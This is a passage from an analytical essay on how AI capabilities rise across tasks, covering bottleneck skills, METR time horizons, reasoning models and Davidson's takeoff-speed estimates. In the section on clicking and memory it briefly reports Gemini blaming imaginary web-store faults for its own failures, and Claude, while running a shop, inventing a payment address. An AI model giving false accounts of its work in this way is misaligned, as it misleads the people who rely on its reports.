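As the formula for soft thresholds showed, an aggregate can look the same whether thresholds are soft, or sharp but scattered. If models succeed on 60% of two-hour tasks, each task may have a 60% chance of success. Or models may always succeed on 60% of the tasks and always fail the rest, because the tasks differ in something other than length, such as the knowledge they require. Either explanation is also consistent with the curve's rise over time.

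The MIT researchers' theory has the same ambiguity. They suppose that a task requires a chain of critical steps and that a model completes some number of them before its first fatal mistake. The slope is −γ/σ, where γ measures how fast the number of steps grows with task length and σ measures all other variation in how far models get. A flat curve can therefore mean that longer tasks have few extra critical steps, or that other differences between tasks outweigh the effect of length. If the number of steps were proportional to length, a slope of −0.27 would require other variation with a standard deviation of nearly seven factors of ten, while the middle 80% of task lengths in the sample spans only 1.7 factors of ten.

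A flat average can even hide tasks on which success falls steeply with length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a single-author preprint, shows this with methods from the statistics of survival. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate λ on a given task, so that its chance of getting through t minutes is e^(−λt). If λ varies between tasks following an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, average success is

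∫ h e^(−hλ) e^(−λt) dλ, from 0 to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + t/h).

This is METR's curve with β = 1. At ten times the horizon, average success is still 9%, but on a task with the average mistake rate, the model succeeds only about 0.005% of the time. Nearly all the successes come from tasks on which the model rarely makes mistakes. Zhao proves that tasks with constant mistake rates can produce any curve of this form with β of at most 1, including the MIT curve, whose β is about 0.12.

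### What repeated attempts reveal

To separate the two explanations, the same model must attempt the same instance several times. The table shows what would happen if single attempts succeeded 60% of the time on average.

| | Every task has a 60% chance | 60% of tasks always succeed, 40% never |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 60% | 60% |
| Two attempts both succeed | 36% | 60% |
| Two attempts disagree | 48% | 0% |
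| Eight attempts all agree | 1.7% | 100% |

The MIT survey includes five answers to each instance, but each comes from a different model, so the survey can't show how consistent any one model is. A study that had each model attempt the same instance several times would also need more than one rater for some answers, since raters may disagree about the same answer. If a model's attempts at an instance mostly had the same result, models would already be reliable on some paid tasks and nearly always fail at others. Testing the next few models on the same instances would then show how quickly tasks move from one group to the other.

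METR's data contain repeated attempts, typically eight by each model on each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt had the same result. If the chance of success depended only on task length and attempts were independent, the figure would be only about 60%. Even that is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. A model's chance of success therefore varies widely among tasks of equal length, and is close to 0 or 1 for most of them. If all 26 models had attempted every task, the average task would have given mixed results for only about four of them.

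The agreement isn't perfect, so thresholds in METR's data aren't perfectly sharp. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. On average across models, this length is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, which puts it between two extremes. If a model always succeeded or always failed at any given task, the two lengths would be equal. If all tasks of the same length had the same odds of success, the four-attempt length would be about five times shorter for a model with β = 1, and shorter still for one with a flatter curve.

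Attempts might also agree because METR ran them in the same batch, where one technical fault could affect them all. Zhao found no clear sign that attempts from the same batch agreed more than attempts from different batches, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest effect.

This is the best evidence that many tasks have fairly sharp thresholds while the average changes gradually, but it comes from software tasks and may not apply to the work in the MIT sample. The MIT researchers' claim that a rising tide makes individual workers less likely to be caught by surprise holds only if single tasks improve gradually too.

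### Broad gains and blocks

In the MIT study, success rates in most job families rose by similar amounts between the older and newer models. That rules out clustering in which AI masters an entire field while making no progress in others. It is weaker evidence against clustering in smaller groups of tasks. If a twentieth of management tasks flipped from failure to success at once, the success rate for management would rise by at most 5 percentage points, which could look like ordinary progress.

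Success can rise faster on one group of tasks than on others even if that group's thresholds don't cluster. *CurveShift* (2026) sorted METR's tasks by length and measured how quickly success rose in each group. After reasoning models arrived, success rose fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. A statistical model in which a single ability rises steadily predicts the same pattern, because success rates change fastest near 50%, and the tasks at that level get longer as systems improve. Only the hardest group gained more than this model predicted.

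Nguyen and Fithian found that the tasks in METR's collection that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are, on average, almost equally hard for AI. Below and above that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in capability at that level of difficulty can raise the horizon sharply. When they plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's original, fairly steady trend.

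Success rates rose together on a smaller group of tasks between two successive models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The public part of METR's collection contains six tasks on which Opus 4.5 did not always succeed. Opus 4.6 still failed one of them every time. On two others, the success rate rose from zero to 83% and 100%, and on the remaining three it rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86%. Four of the five tasks with higher success rates belong to RE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems in AI research. METR notes that Opus 4.6 is especially good at that kind of work. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

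Those five tasks are about 2% of the collection, so their flipping hardly changes the share of tasks that AI can do. It changes the time horizon much more, because METR has few long tasks. Without the public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that the drop is mostly noise from relying on so few tasks.

The largest gap METR reports is between using a computer through its visual display and doing software and research tasks. Time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributes to problems such as poor perception. If time horizons double every four months, that is a lag of about two years. The gap affects many otherwise different tasks at once because they all require a model to see what is on the screen.

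## When many tasks wait for the same skill

An AI system that works through a screen can't file an expense claim, book a flight or update a customer's address until it can click in the right place. Clicking is a bottleneck skill, meaning that many otherwise different tasks fail without it. If the system already has every other skill it needs, all three tasks flip together when it learns to click. The averaging argument depends on tasks having scattered thresholds, and a shared skill is the most obvious reason they might not.

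### Tasks as lists of skills

Suppose each task requires a list of skills, and a system succeeds at the task only if it has all of them. The task's threshold is then the threshold of the hardest skill on its list. When the system acquires a new skill, the aggregate rises by the combined weight of the tasks for which that was the only missing skill. The system still fails the other tasks that need the skill, because it lacks at least one more skill on their lists.

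The size of the jump depends on both how many tasks require the skill and when the system learns it. Nearly all office work requires reading, but a system that learns to read first can still do almost none of that work. If it learned to read last, it would become able to do nearly all office work at once.

For a simple calculation, suppose there are N skills and each task needs k of them, picked at random. All tasks have equal weight. Once a system has m skills, the share of tasks it can do is approximately

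(m/N)^k.

The last skill unlocks exactly k/N of all tasks, because that share of tasks requires it and the AI has already learned every other skill they need. The table gives exact figures for N = 100.

| Skills acquired | Aggregate, 1 skill per task | Aggregate, 5 skills per task | Aggregate, 20 skills per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 3% | below 0.01% |
| 80 | 80% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 90 | 90% | 58% | 9.5% |
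| 95 | 95% | 77% | 32% |
| 99 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If there are 100 skills and each task needs only one, every new skill adds one percentage point to the aggregate score. But if each task needs 20 skills, a system with 90 of the 100 can do slightly less than 10% of the tasks. The last ten skills then add about 90 points, 20 of which come from the final skill alone.

If ten skills arrive each year, the aggregate in the 20-skill case reaches 9.5% after nine years, a gain of about one point a year. The tenth year adds 90 points, or about 85 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts would call this a moderate discontinuity, close to its threshold for a large one, even though the skills arrived at a steady rate.

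The last skill can add more than earlier ones simply because it comes last. Once a model has 90 skills, each of the ten missing ones is on a fifth of all the lists. But only 27% of tasks lack exactly one skill, and these are divided among the ten missing skills, so the 91st adds just 2.7 points. The same skill would have added 20 points if it had come last.

The final rise is especially abrupt when skills are evenly spaced. With very many such skills, the share of tasks solved goes from 10% to 90% in about an eighth of the time for tasks that need 20 skills as for tasks that need one. If the skills' thresholds follow a bell curve instead, the rise takes about half as long as for single-skill tasks, because the hardest few skills are acquired at long intervals. With an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail of hard skills, it takes over a third longer than for single-skill tasks.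 Requiring many skills therefore shortens the rise only if the hardest ones are acquired fairly close together.

### Science as a task that needs every piece

In a written exchange in late 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated whether AI could do science before it was generally intelligent. Ngo expected more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky described science as many shallow steps, a lot of medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and argued that putting them together "requires having all the lego blocks available". On this view, a system without the deep steps does no science, even if it writes fluent scientific prose.

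Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Ngo suggested that it would do only a very small part of the work of inventing nanotechnology, because it cannot generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that it also lacks the machinery to do anything with such concepts. In the model above, AlphaFold supplies one of the many skills the task requires.

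Yudkowsky also argued more generally that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth functions, and that people imagine the whole is smooth only when they don't know its parts. Human history had a threshold in communication or culture, so he thought the history of AI would probably have some odd ones too. That is reasonable, but the averaging argument already allows for thresholds in the parts. His point implies a jump in the total only if a large share of tasks depend on the same threshold.

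People might be the best place to look for such a threshold. Ngo asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky answered that science might not get much past its present point, and that such a civilisation might never build AGI. Ngo found it a surprising coincidence that humans would be so close to the threshold. Yudkowsky replied that it was no coincidence, since if less intelligence were enough, a less intelligent species would already have done it. This explains why humans would be near a threshold if there is one, but not why there would be one. Ngo pointed out that people could improve spears and ploughs by tinkering, though nobody could have found relativity that way.

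They also disagreed in a way that could be tested. Ngo expected AI to surpass people of low ability at research before AGI arrived. He thought it would be odd if narrow systems then stalled in the small gap between those people and the best scientists. Yudkowsky suspected that narrow systems would stall before they reached even the bottom of the human range. He said it would be quite weird for an AI to talk like a person and run its own company for a long time yet still be poor at science.

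### Partial skills and borrowed skills

In the model, a system either has a skill or lacks it, but systems usually acquire skills gradually, which spreads out the rise in overall capability. If planning is the only skill missing for 20% of tasks, and it improves evenly over two years, those tasks still improve together, but the aggregate gains 10 points a year instead of 20 in a day.

Partial skill supports the averaging argument more if tasks require different amounts of the same skill. Booking a flight takes a few steps of planning, while managing the construction of a hospital takes thousands, so the two tasks have different planning thresholds. A single skill may in practice have as many thresholds as there are tasks that use it.

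People can also supply what a system lacks. Ngo argued that we should generally expect few thresholds in AI's impact because people will be filling in the gaps at any point. He thought culture had been a sharp threshold for humans because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from.

In the 20-skill case, if people supply up to two missing skills on each task, the share of tasks that get done rises from 0.7% to 18% when AI has 80 skills, and from 9.5% to 68% when it has 90. Once AI has 99 skills, people and AI together can do every task, so the last skill doesn't increase the share that gets done. But the share AI can do alone still jumps by 20 percentage points, which removes the need for people on those tasks all at once.

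Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He expected companies to build industries in which people did most of the work and AI did one thing, so he expected little effect on GDP before AI could bypass the human economy entirely. Both men thought people would fill the gaps in AI's abilities, but they disagreed about how much AI could achieve with that help before it gained the last missing skills.

Ngo added that people would find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems, for example by training one system to produce the simulations that another needs. Yudkowsky objected that if there are too few examples to train a system on a task, there are also too few to train another system to generate more. One system can therefore make up for what another lacks only if it isn't limited by the same bottleneck.

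### Known bottlenecks attract effort

Developers have a strong reason to work on a skill whose absence is blocking many valuable tasks. If they succeed early, while most of those tasks still lack other skills too, the new skill causes only a small jump. In the 20-skill case, acquiring a skill 91st instead of 100th reduces the jump from 20 points to 2.7.

Developers must first know what the bottleneck is, though. Yudkowsky gave the example of neural networks, which for a long time nobody could train with more than a few layers because the signals that guide training exploded or died out on the way through. Around 2006, by his account, Geoffrey Hinton and a colleague found a way to prepare the layers one at a time, which perhaps doubled the usable number from three to six. Yudkowsky thought the method mainly drew attention to the problem, and that this more or less started modern deep learning.

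Yudkowsky was unsure of some of the details, and Ngo said the story did not fit his impression of earlier bottlenecks. If the story is right, large networks did not work for years, but effort came quickly once researchers had identified the problem. This reply to the bottleneck argument is therefore much stronger for problems that researchers have already identified.

### Answering multiple-choice questions

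Researchers have been able to analyze how one shared skill changed scores on unrelated questions in MMLU, a test of four-choice questions from 57 subjects. For years, small language models did no better on it than guessing, while larger ones did well. To find out why, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

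They first noticed that models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. In the usual form of the test, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. They then asked the same questions in cloze form, where the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the likeliest. The newer models' lead fell to less than one point, which suggests they had hardly more knowledge than the older ones and were mainly better at picking from a list.

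ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag normally use the cloze form, and the newer models had no significant lead on them. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did the reverse, rewriting both tests as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. The researchers then briefly trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and the leads almost vanished.

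This training also lowered the threshold. The older models' MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 10²² operations of training computation. After brief training on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, about 6% as much. Plotted against training computation on a logarithmic scale, the scores also fell much closer to a straight line. The models' knowledge had been growing gradually, but their scores hadn't shown it because they lacked a skill the test required.

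The sudden improvement on MMLU remained when the researchers used a score that gives credit for partial confidence, so a change of scoring does not explain it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* similarly found that when several training runs included some MMLU data, their MMLU results formed two separate groups, even on a continuous measure, while their ordinary losses on text formed only one.

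*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks individual facts through the training of one model, which it tests in six question formats. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, at multiple choice after 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice after 868,000. The multiple-choice format delayed a large block of the facts tested, though only 72% became available in that format by the step at which the researchers expected them. For sentence completion, the figure was 32%.

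This is a clear but mild case of clustering. The missing skill took little training to teach, and the block consisted of test questions that the models could already answer in another form. The change would not have been noticeable in work without multiple-choice questions. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which newer models led by 19 points. Training on similar problems also removed that lead, but 600,000 practice problems may teach a good deal of mathematics as well as the format.

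### Reasoning step by step

A more important candidate is the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI trained o1-preview and o1-mini to do this and released both in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best score on its index had been 130 since June 2024, until o1-preview scored 135.77 and o1-mini 136.64.

The record had risen by only 3.8 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 and June 2024, or 3 points a year. At that pace, o1-preview's gain of 5.8 points equals 1.9 years of progress. A line fitted to all the leading non-reasoning models up to February 2025 rises faster, by about 6 points a year, and o1-preview is only six months ahead of it. Both figures are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. They are also uncertain, because the 90% interval for o1-preview's score runs from 132.2 to 139.3.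 *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also cautions that the gaps between scores on this index, like those on an IQ scale, depend on modelling assumptions.

Reasoning training was not the only way to reach this level. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI classifies as a non-reasoning model, scored 137.63 in February 2025, more than either of the first two reasoning models had scored five and a half months earlier, though it may have used far more computing power. Other developers also caught up quickly. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.72.

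The faster progress afterwards mattered more than the initial jump. The fitted line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models in September 2024, and 8.3 points above it by the end of February 2025. If many tasks had been failing only because models couldn't reason in steps, most of the gain should have come at once.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training, on every benchmark for which such pairs existed. Scores showed essentially no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its original training compute to match o1. Estimates for contest mathematics were also around ten times, though the plausible range ran from no gain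 to a factor of 100.

Scores barely moved on GeoBench, in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Epoch AI suspects that weak vision and hard-to-check answers are part of the reason. Neither fully explains the results, since reasoning models did improve on another test that uses images.

Other comparisons also show gains that are broad but uneven. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects, according to *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, a collection of published results. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, human judges who didn't know which model had written each answer strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check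 answers and so reward the model for correct ones.

Step-by-step reasoning was therefore a shared skill, but many of the tasks it improved did not strictly require it. Two earlier versions of GPT-4o already scored about 49% on MATH level 5, a set of hard high-school contest problems. If every problem had required a skill the models lacked, that score would have been near zero. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the extra thinking. Thinking time can be increased gradually, which makes a sharp threshold less likely.

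### Clicking, remembering and staying on course

Using a computer looks more like a true bottleneck. METR's much shorter time horizons for visual computer use also suggest this. In the talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, gives an example from a website called AI Village, where several AI models competed to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini lost and wrote a blog post blaming faults in the web store, including an unresponsive button and a directory it could not open. The editors added that nearly all the faults were imaginary and that Gemini was just unable to click correctly.

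Memory may be another skill that many tasks need. When OpenAI changed two settings that control what GPT-5.6 Sol remembers, the model completed every level of a game that had stopped other leading models, so the later levels had depended on something outside the model. Long office projects may not have the same bottleneck, because a person working with the system can keep notes for it.

Many tasks also share a need for reliability, but this would not make them flip together, because longer tasks need more of it. A task with ten times as many steps needs a mistake rate about ten times lower, just as longer answers needed a lower error rate per token.

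These cases do not show how large the resulting jump would be. To find out, someone would have to measure the share of paid work for which clicking or memory is the only skill AI systems lack. A system that learned to click perfectly might still fail at the expense claim because it did not know which costs the company refunds.

### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, which seems at first to favour a jump in overall capability. Across its main benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked all the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones, such as mathematics and coding. The range of models inflates these figures, because a model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on nearly any test.

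Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for what lies behind the correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. The second was only borderline significant, and the others looked like noise.

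In the second component, scores on tests of computer use and office work rose together, while scores on tests of video, images and very hard mathematics fell. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this component, which explains the title. The pattern is consistent with computer-use tasks sharing a skill, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic having chosen to concentrate on those tasks.

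Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on AI evaluation, Burnell et al. found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one that same year. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyses 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. He notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to the correlations between abilities, not simply the number of abilities.

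Tasks that depend on one dominant factor can still flip at different times, because they may need different amounts of it. On an optician's chart, for example, whether a person can read each line depends on one ability, sharpness of sight, so anyone who can read a small line can also read the larger ones. People's results on different lines are strongly related, but someone whose sight slowly improves becomes able to read the lines one after another, because the letters differ in size.

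In the earlier example of a hundred tasks, a single number, c, determines success on every task in both the scattered and the clustered case, so the common factor is as strong as it could be. Yet the largest step is 10 points in the scattered case and 60 in the clustered one. Epoch AI's index also places benchmarks on a single scale, and models master them at different points along it.

The common factor matters more for premise 4, that capability itself advances in small steps. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines success on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Claude's strength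 at programming did not make it exceptional at advanced mathematics.

In the deep world, one discovery could improve performance on every task, while a general jump in the contingent world is much less likely because many separate projects would have to succeed at about the same time. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. To tell them apart, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for, but outsiders do not know what the training data contained.

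### Why AI skills may stay uneven

Toner argues that AI may remain very uneven, or "jagged", even as it improves. Developers can train a system much more easily on tasks with answers they can check, such as mathematics and code, than on business strategy or planning a child's summer. Tasks also differ in how easily people can give a model the context it needs. A programmer can paste in a whole code base, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants has to know which guidance is out of date, which office to ask for an exception and whether to call or email. Some systems also have to deal with people who are trying to deceive them, and some jobs depend on handling objects or on relationships built up over years.

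Many people expect this unevenness to disappear, partly because AI that can do AI research could repair its own weaknesses. Toner allows that they might be right and does not claim that any of these tasks is out of reach. She asks for more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

If she is right, thresholds will remain scattered, which supports premise 2. But each of her reasons also applies to a large group of tasks. Business strategy, event planning and fiction are all hard to check, so a general method of training on hard-to-check answers could improve all three. Epoch AI mentions that OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad included techniques meant for such tasks in general. Thresholds can differ between groups of tasks and still cluster within each group, and if a few groups were very large, overall capability would rise in a few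 large steps.

### Finding a bottleneck before it goes

The aggregate gives little warning of a shared bottleneck, because a task that lacks one skill counts as a failure just like a task that lacks ten. A better measure would be the number of skills each failed task still lacks. In the 20-skill case, the average number falls in a straight line, from 20 at the start to 10 after 50 skills and 2 after 90. The aggregate, by contrast, hardly changes over the first 80 skills.

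Records of failed attempts are a natural place to look for a skill that many tasks are waiting for. If expense claims, flight bookings and address changes all fail when the system has to click something, one improvement may flip all three. The failures were more varied in the small shop that Anthropic let Claude run, another of Toner's examples. Claude passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15, invented a payment address, sold metal cubes at a loss and told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer. No single improvement would obviously fix all of these. A person has to judge the causes, since a system's own account of its failures can be as wrong as Gemini's.

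A more direct test is to supply the suspected skill and count how many failures turn into successes. For example, an evaluator could have a person do the clicking and leave every other decision to the AI. The cloze form of MMLU was a similar test, since it removed the need to pick from a list and showed that the models already had the knowledge.

Brief extra training can also supply a missing skill. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) trains models on tasks they still fail and uses the results to predict when larger models will succeed without such training. It mainly tests MMLU and GSM8K, and also varies the amount of extra training. As with GSM8K above, it is hard to tell whether the training supplied one missing skill or taught the whole task.

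Testing one skill at a time can also miss a large jump. With 90 of the 100 skills in place, adding any one of the missing ten raises the aggregate by only 2.7 points, while adding all ten raises it by 90. Testing the ten separately would make each look like a minor bottleneck.

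## How the spread of thresholds sets the speed of the rise

Even if no large group of tasks ever flips at once, the aggregate could go from small to nearly complete in months, or take half a century. The time depends on how far apart the easy and hard tasks lie and how fast capability crosses that distance, the two quantities in the earlier formula. Davidson (2023) tried to estimate both in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

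### Measuring the distance in computing power

Davidson measures capability by *effective compute*, the number of operations used to train a system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If one operation with 2025 algorithms achieves as much as ten did with 2020 algorithms, it counts as ten. This assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the methods of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. Anyone who thinks the field is still missing a basic idea, as in Yudkowsky's picture of the last gear, will reject that assumption.

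Davidson measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year. Labour earns about half of a world output of roughly $100 trillion, so a fifth of that work is worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought AI could reach 5% through a single success such as automated driving, and that by 50% it might already have transformed the economy.

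He calls the distance between the two points the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and measures it in factors of ten. His best guess was four, meaning that AI that can do everything needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do a fifth. He considered anything from one to eight plausible.

### Where the estimate of the gap comes from

The effective compute needed for AGI sets an upper limit on the gap. Davidson's median guess was that AGI would need 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. He doubted that about 10²⁷ operations, 300 times the compute behind the best AI of the time, would be enough for 20% of tasks. On these estimates, the gap between 20% of tasks and AGI is at most nine orders of magnitude.

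Two arguments about language models suggest a gap of about half that size or more. GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements like that one might cross the gap, which would take about five orders of magnitude more compute. Language models also seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with four orders of magnitude less compute than others. He expected a wider range for paid work, which is more varied than the benchmarks.

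Comparing brain sizes gives a much smaller estimate of the gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. If that relationship held far outside the human range, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which Davidson thought enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude of compute. But as Davidson acknowledges, this argument treats intelligence as a single scale and leaves out the possibility that AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others, which would scatter the thresholds.

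Companies find it hard to hand over a fifth of a job without reorganising the rest, so AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may have to be nearly good enough to do them all, which would narrow the gap between those two levels. But the easy tasks may need only training examples that last seconds, while the hardest need examples that last months. A month is about five orders of magnitude longer than ten seconds, so in that case the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude.

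None of this evidence measures the thresholds of actual tasks. The estimate of four is a compromise between analogies whose results differ by a factor of a thousand or more in compute.

### Years to cross it

The effective compute of the largest training run grows when algorithms improve, chips become cheaper or developers spend more. Measured in orders of magnitude, these three growth rates add up. Davidson first estimated the total assuming no help from AI, and expected about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, falling to 0.4 once developers could no longer claim a larger share of the world's AI chips. At an average of 0.5 a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross.

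Actual growth had been faster. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, puts growth over the previous decade at about one order of magnitude a year. Of that, 0.5 came from spending, 0.1 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from algorithms. More recent publications use similar figures. Korinek and Suh cite a doubling of training compute every six months, or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, cites 0.4 a year for algorithms. The underlying measurements date from before 2025, so the rate in 2026 may differ.

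| Gap, in orders of magnitude | Years at 0.5 a year | Years at 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 |

The two rates differ partly because Davidson was cautious about algorithms. He assumed that their efficiency doubles every two and a half years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, while a rate of 0.4 means a doubling every nine months.

If thresholds are spread evenly across a gap of four orders of magnitude, each order of magnitude adds 20 percentage points to the aggregate. At one order of magnitude a year, the aggregate rises by less than two points a month. But a step as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would add about 50 points in one release.

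### When AI does the research

The table holds the speed of progress fixed. But AI research also consists of tasks, with thresholds on the same scale. Once AI can do some of these tasks, capability rises faster, even before it can do all of them.

Davidson uses a standard model of automation from economics. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each. AI can match that on its own half, so research goes at least twice as fast. More generally, automating a share a of the tasks multiplies speed by at least

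1 / (1 − a).

Suppose this applies to all growth in effective compute, and research tasks are as hard as other tasks on average. As AI crosses the gap, a rises evenly from 20% to 100%, so the share left to people falls from 80% to zero and averages 40%. The crossing therefore takes 40% as long as it otherwise would. A gap of four orders of magnitude, which would take four years at one order of magnitude a year, takes 1.6 years, so the crossing is 2.5 times as fast. Davidson's far more detailed simulations gave about the same factor, cutting his best-guess crossing from 12 years to five.

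The formula fails near full automation, because it gives infinite speed when AI does everything. Limiting the speed-up to tenfold barely changes the result, since the last stretch takes so little time. It matters more that automating research does not directly increase spending. If the speed-up applies only to algorithms and cheaper computing, which supplied half of the past growth, a gap of four takes 2.1 years.

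How quickly AI crosses a wide gap depends heavily on where the research tasks lie within it. The next table assumes a gap of eight orders of magnitude, a starting speed of one order of magnitude a year, and a speed-up of at most tenfold that applies to all growth.

| Thresholds of AI research tasks | Years to cross |
|---|---|
| No help from AI | 8.0 |
| Research stays 20% automated until halfway, then catches up | 4.8 |
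| Same spread as other tasks | 3.3 |
| Research fully automated by halfway | 2.0 |

In the last case, AI crosses a gap of eight in half the time that a gap of four takes without help. A wide spread therefore guarantees a slow rise only if AI research is not among the easier tasks. Davidson assumed that research was somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so that by the time AI could do 20% of all tasks, it might already do 40% of the research.

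The effect could weaken because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work, and because experiments need chips, however many AI researchers are available to design them. Davidson's model includes both limits. From past data, he estimated that each doubling of total spending to date on software research has produced roughly 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of algorithms. If doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, a figure above 1 means that each round of improvement supplies more than enough research effort to produce the next. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also conclude from empirical evidence that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

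*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later paper by Davidson and a co-author, examines what happens once AI has fully automated AI research. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Ten years of progress in one year would arrive nine years early, just short of a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, even though the curve would have no break. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. A commenter worried that the paper's formal presentation would make readers think the numbers were better supported than they are.

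### Under a year without a jump

To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, Davidson ran his model 10,000 times with different values. The median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took 0.8 years or less and a fifth took 1.2 years or less, so roughly 15% finished within a year. Capability always rises continuously in this model, so even these short crossings involve no discontinuity. Most of them combine a narrow gap with plenty of room to put more of the world's chips into a single training run. In some, AI had already automated much of AI research by the 20% mark.

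In his own forecast, he added about ten percentage points to the chance of a crossing in under a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump that the model cannot represent. He also generally lengthened crossings by about 30%, because companies take time to adopt AI and move people to other work. As of 2023, this gave about a 25% chance that a crossing would take less than one year, a 50% chance of less than three and an 80% chance of less than ten. He said these probabilities were still changing a lot. He gave only about a 6% chance to a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human level, so most of his probability of a very fast rise did not depend on such a jump.

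The size of the gap and the speed of crossing it are also linked. If AGI needs relatively little compute, the gap can't be very wide, and developers will reach it before they have used up the world's supply of chips, so they can cross it faster. When Davidson lowered his median requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ operations, the median time to cross the gap fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

For a fixed requirement, a wider gap makes the crossing slower, but the crossing ends sooner because the easiest tasks have lower thresholds and AI starts to help with research earlier. Evidence that thresholds are widely spread should therefore make people expect a more gradual rise, but not necessarily a later AGI.

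### How the last tasks behave

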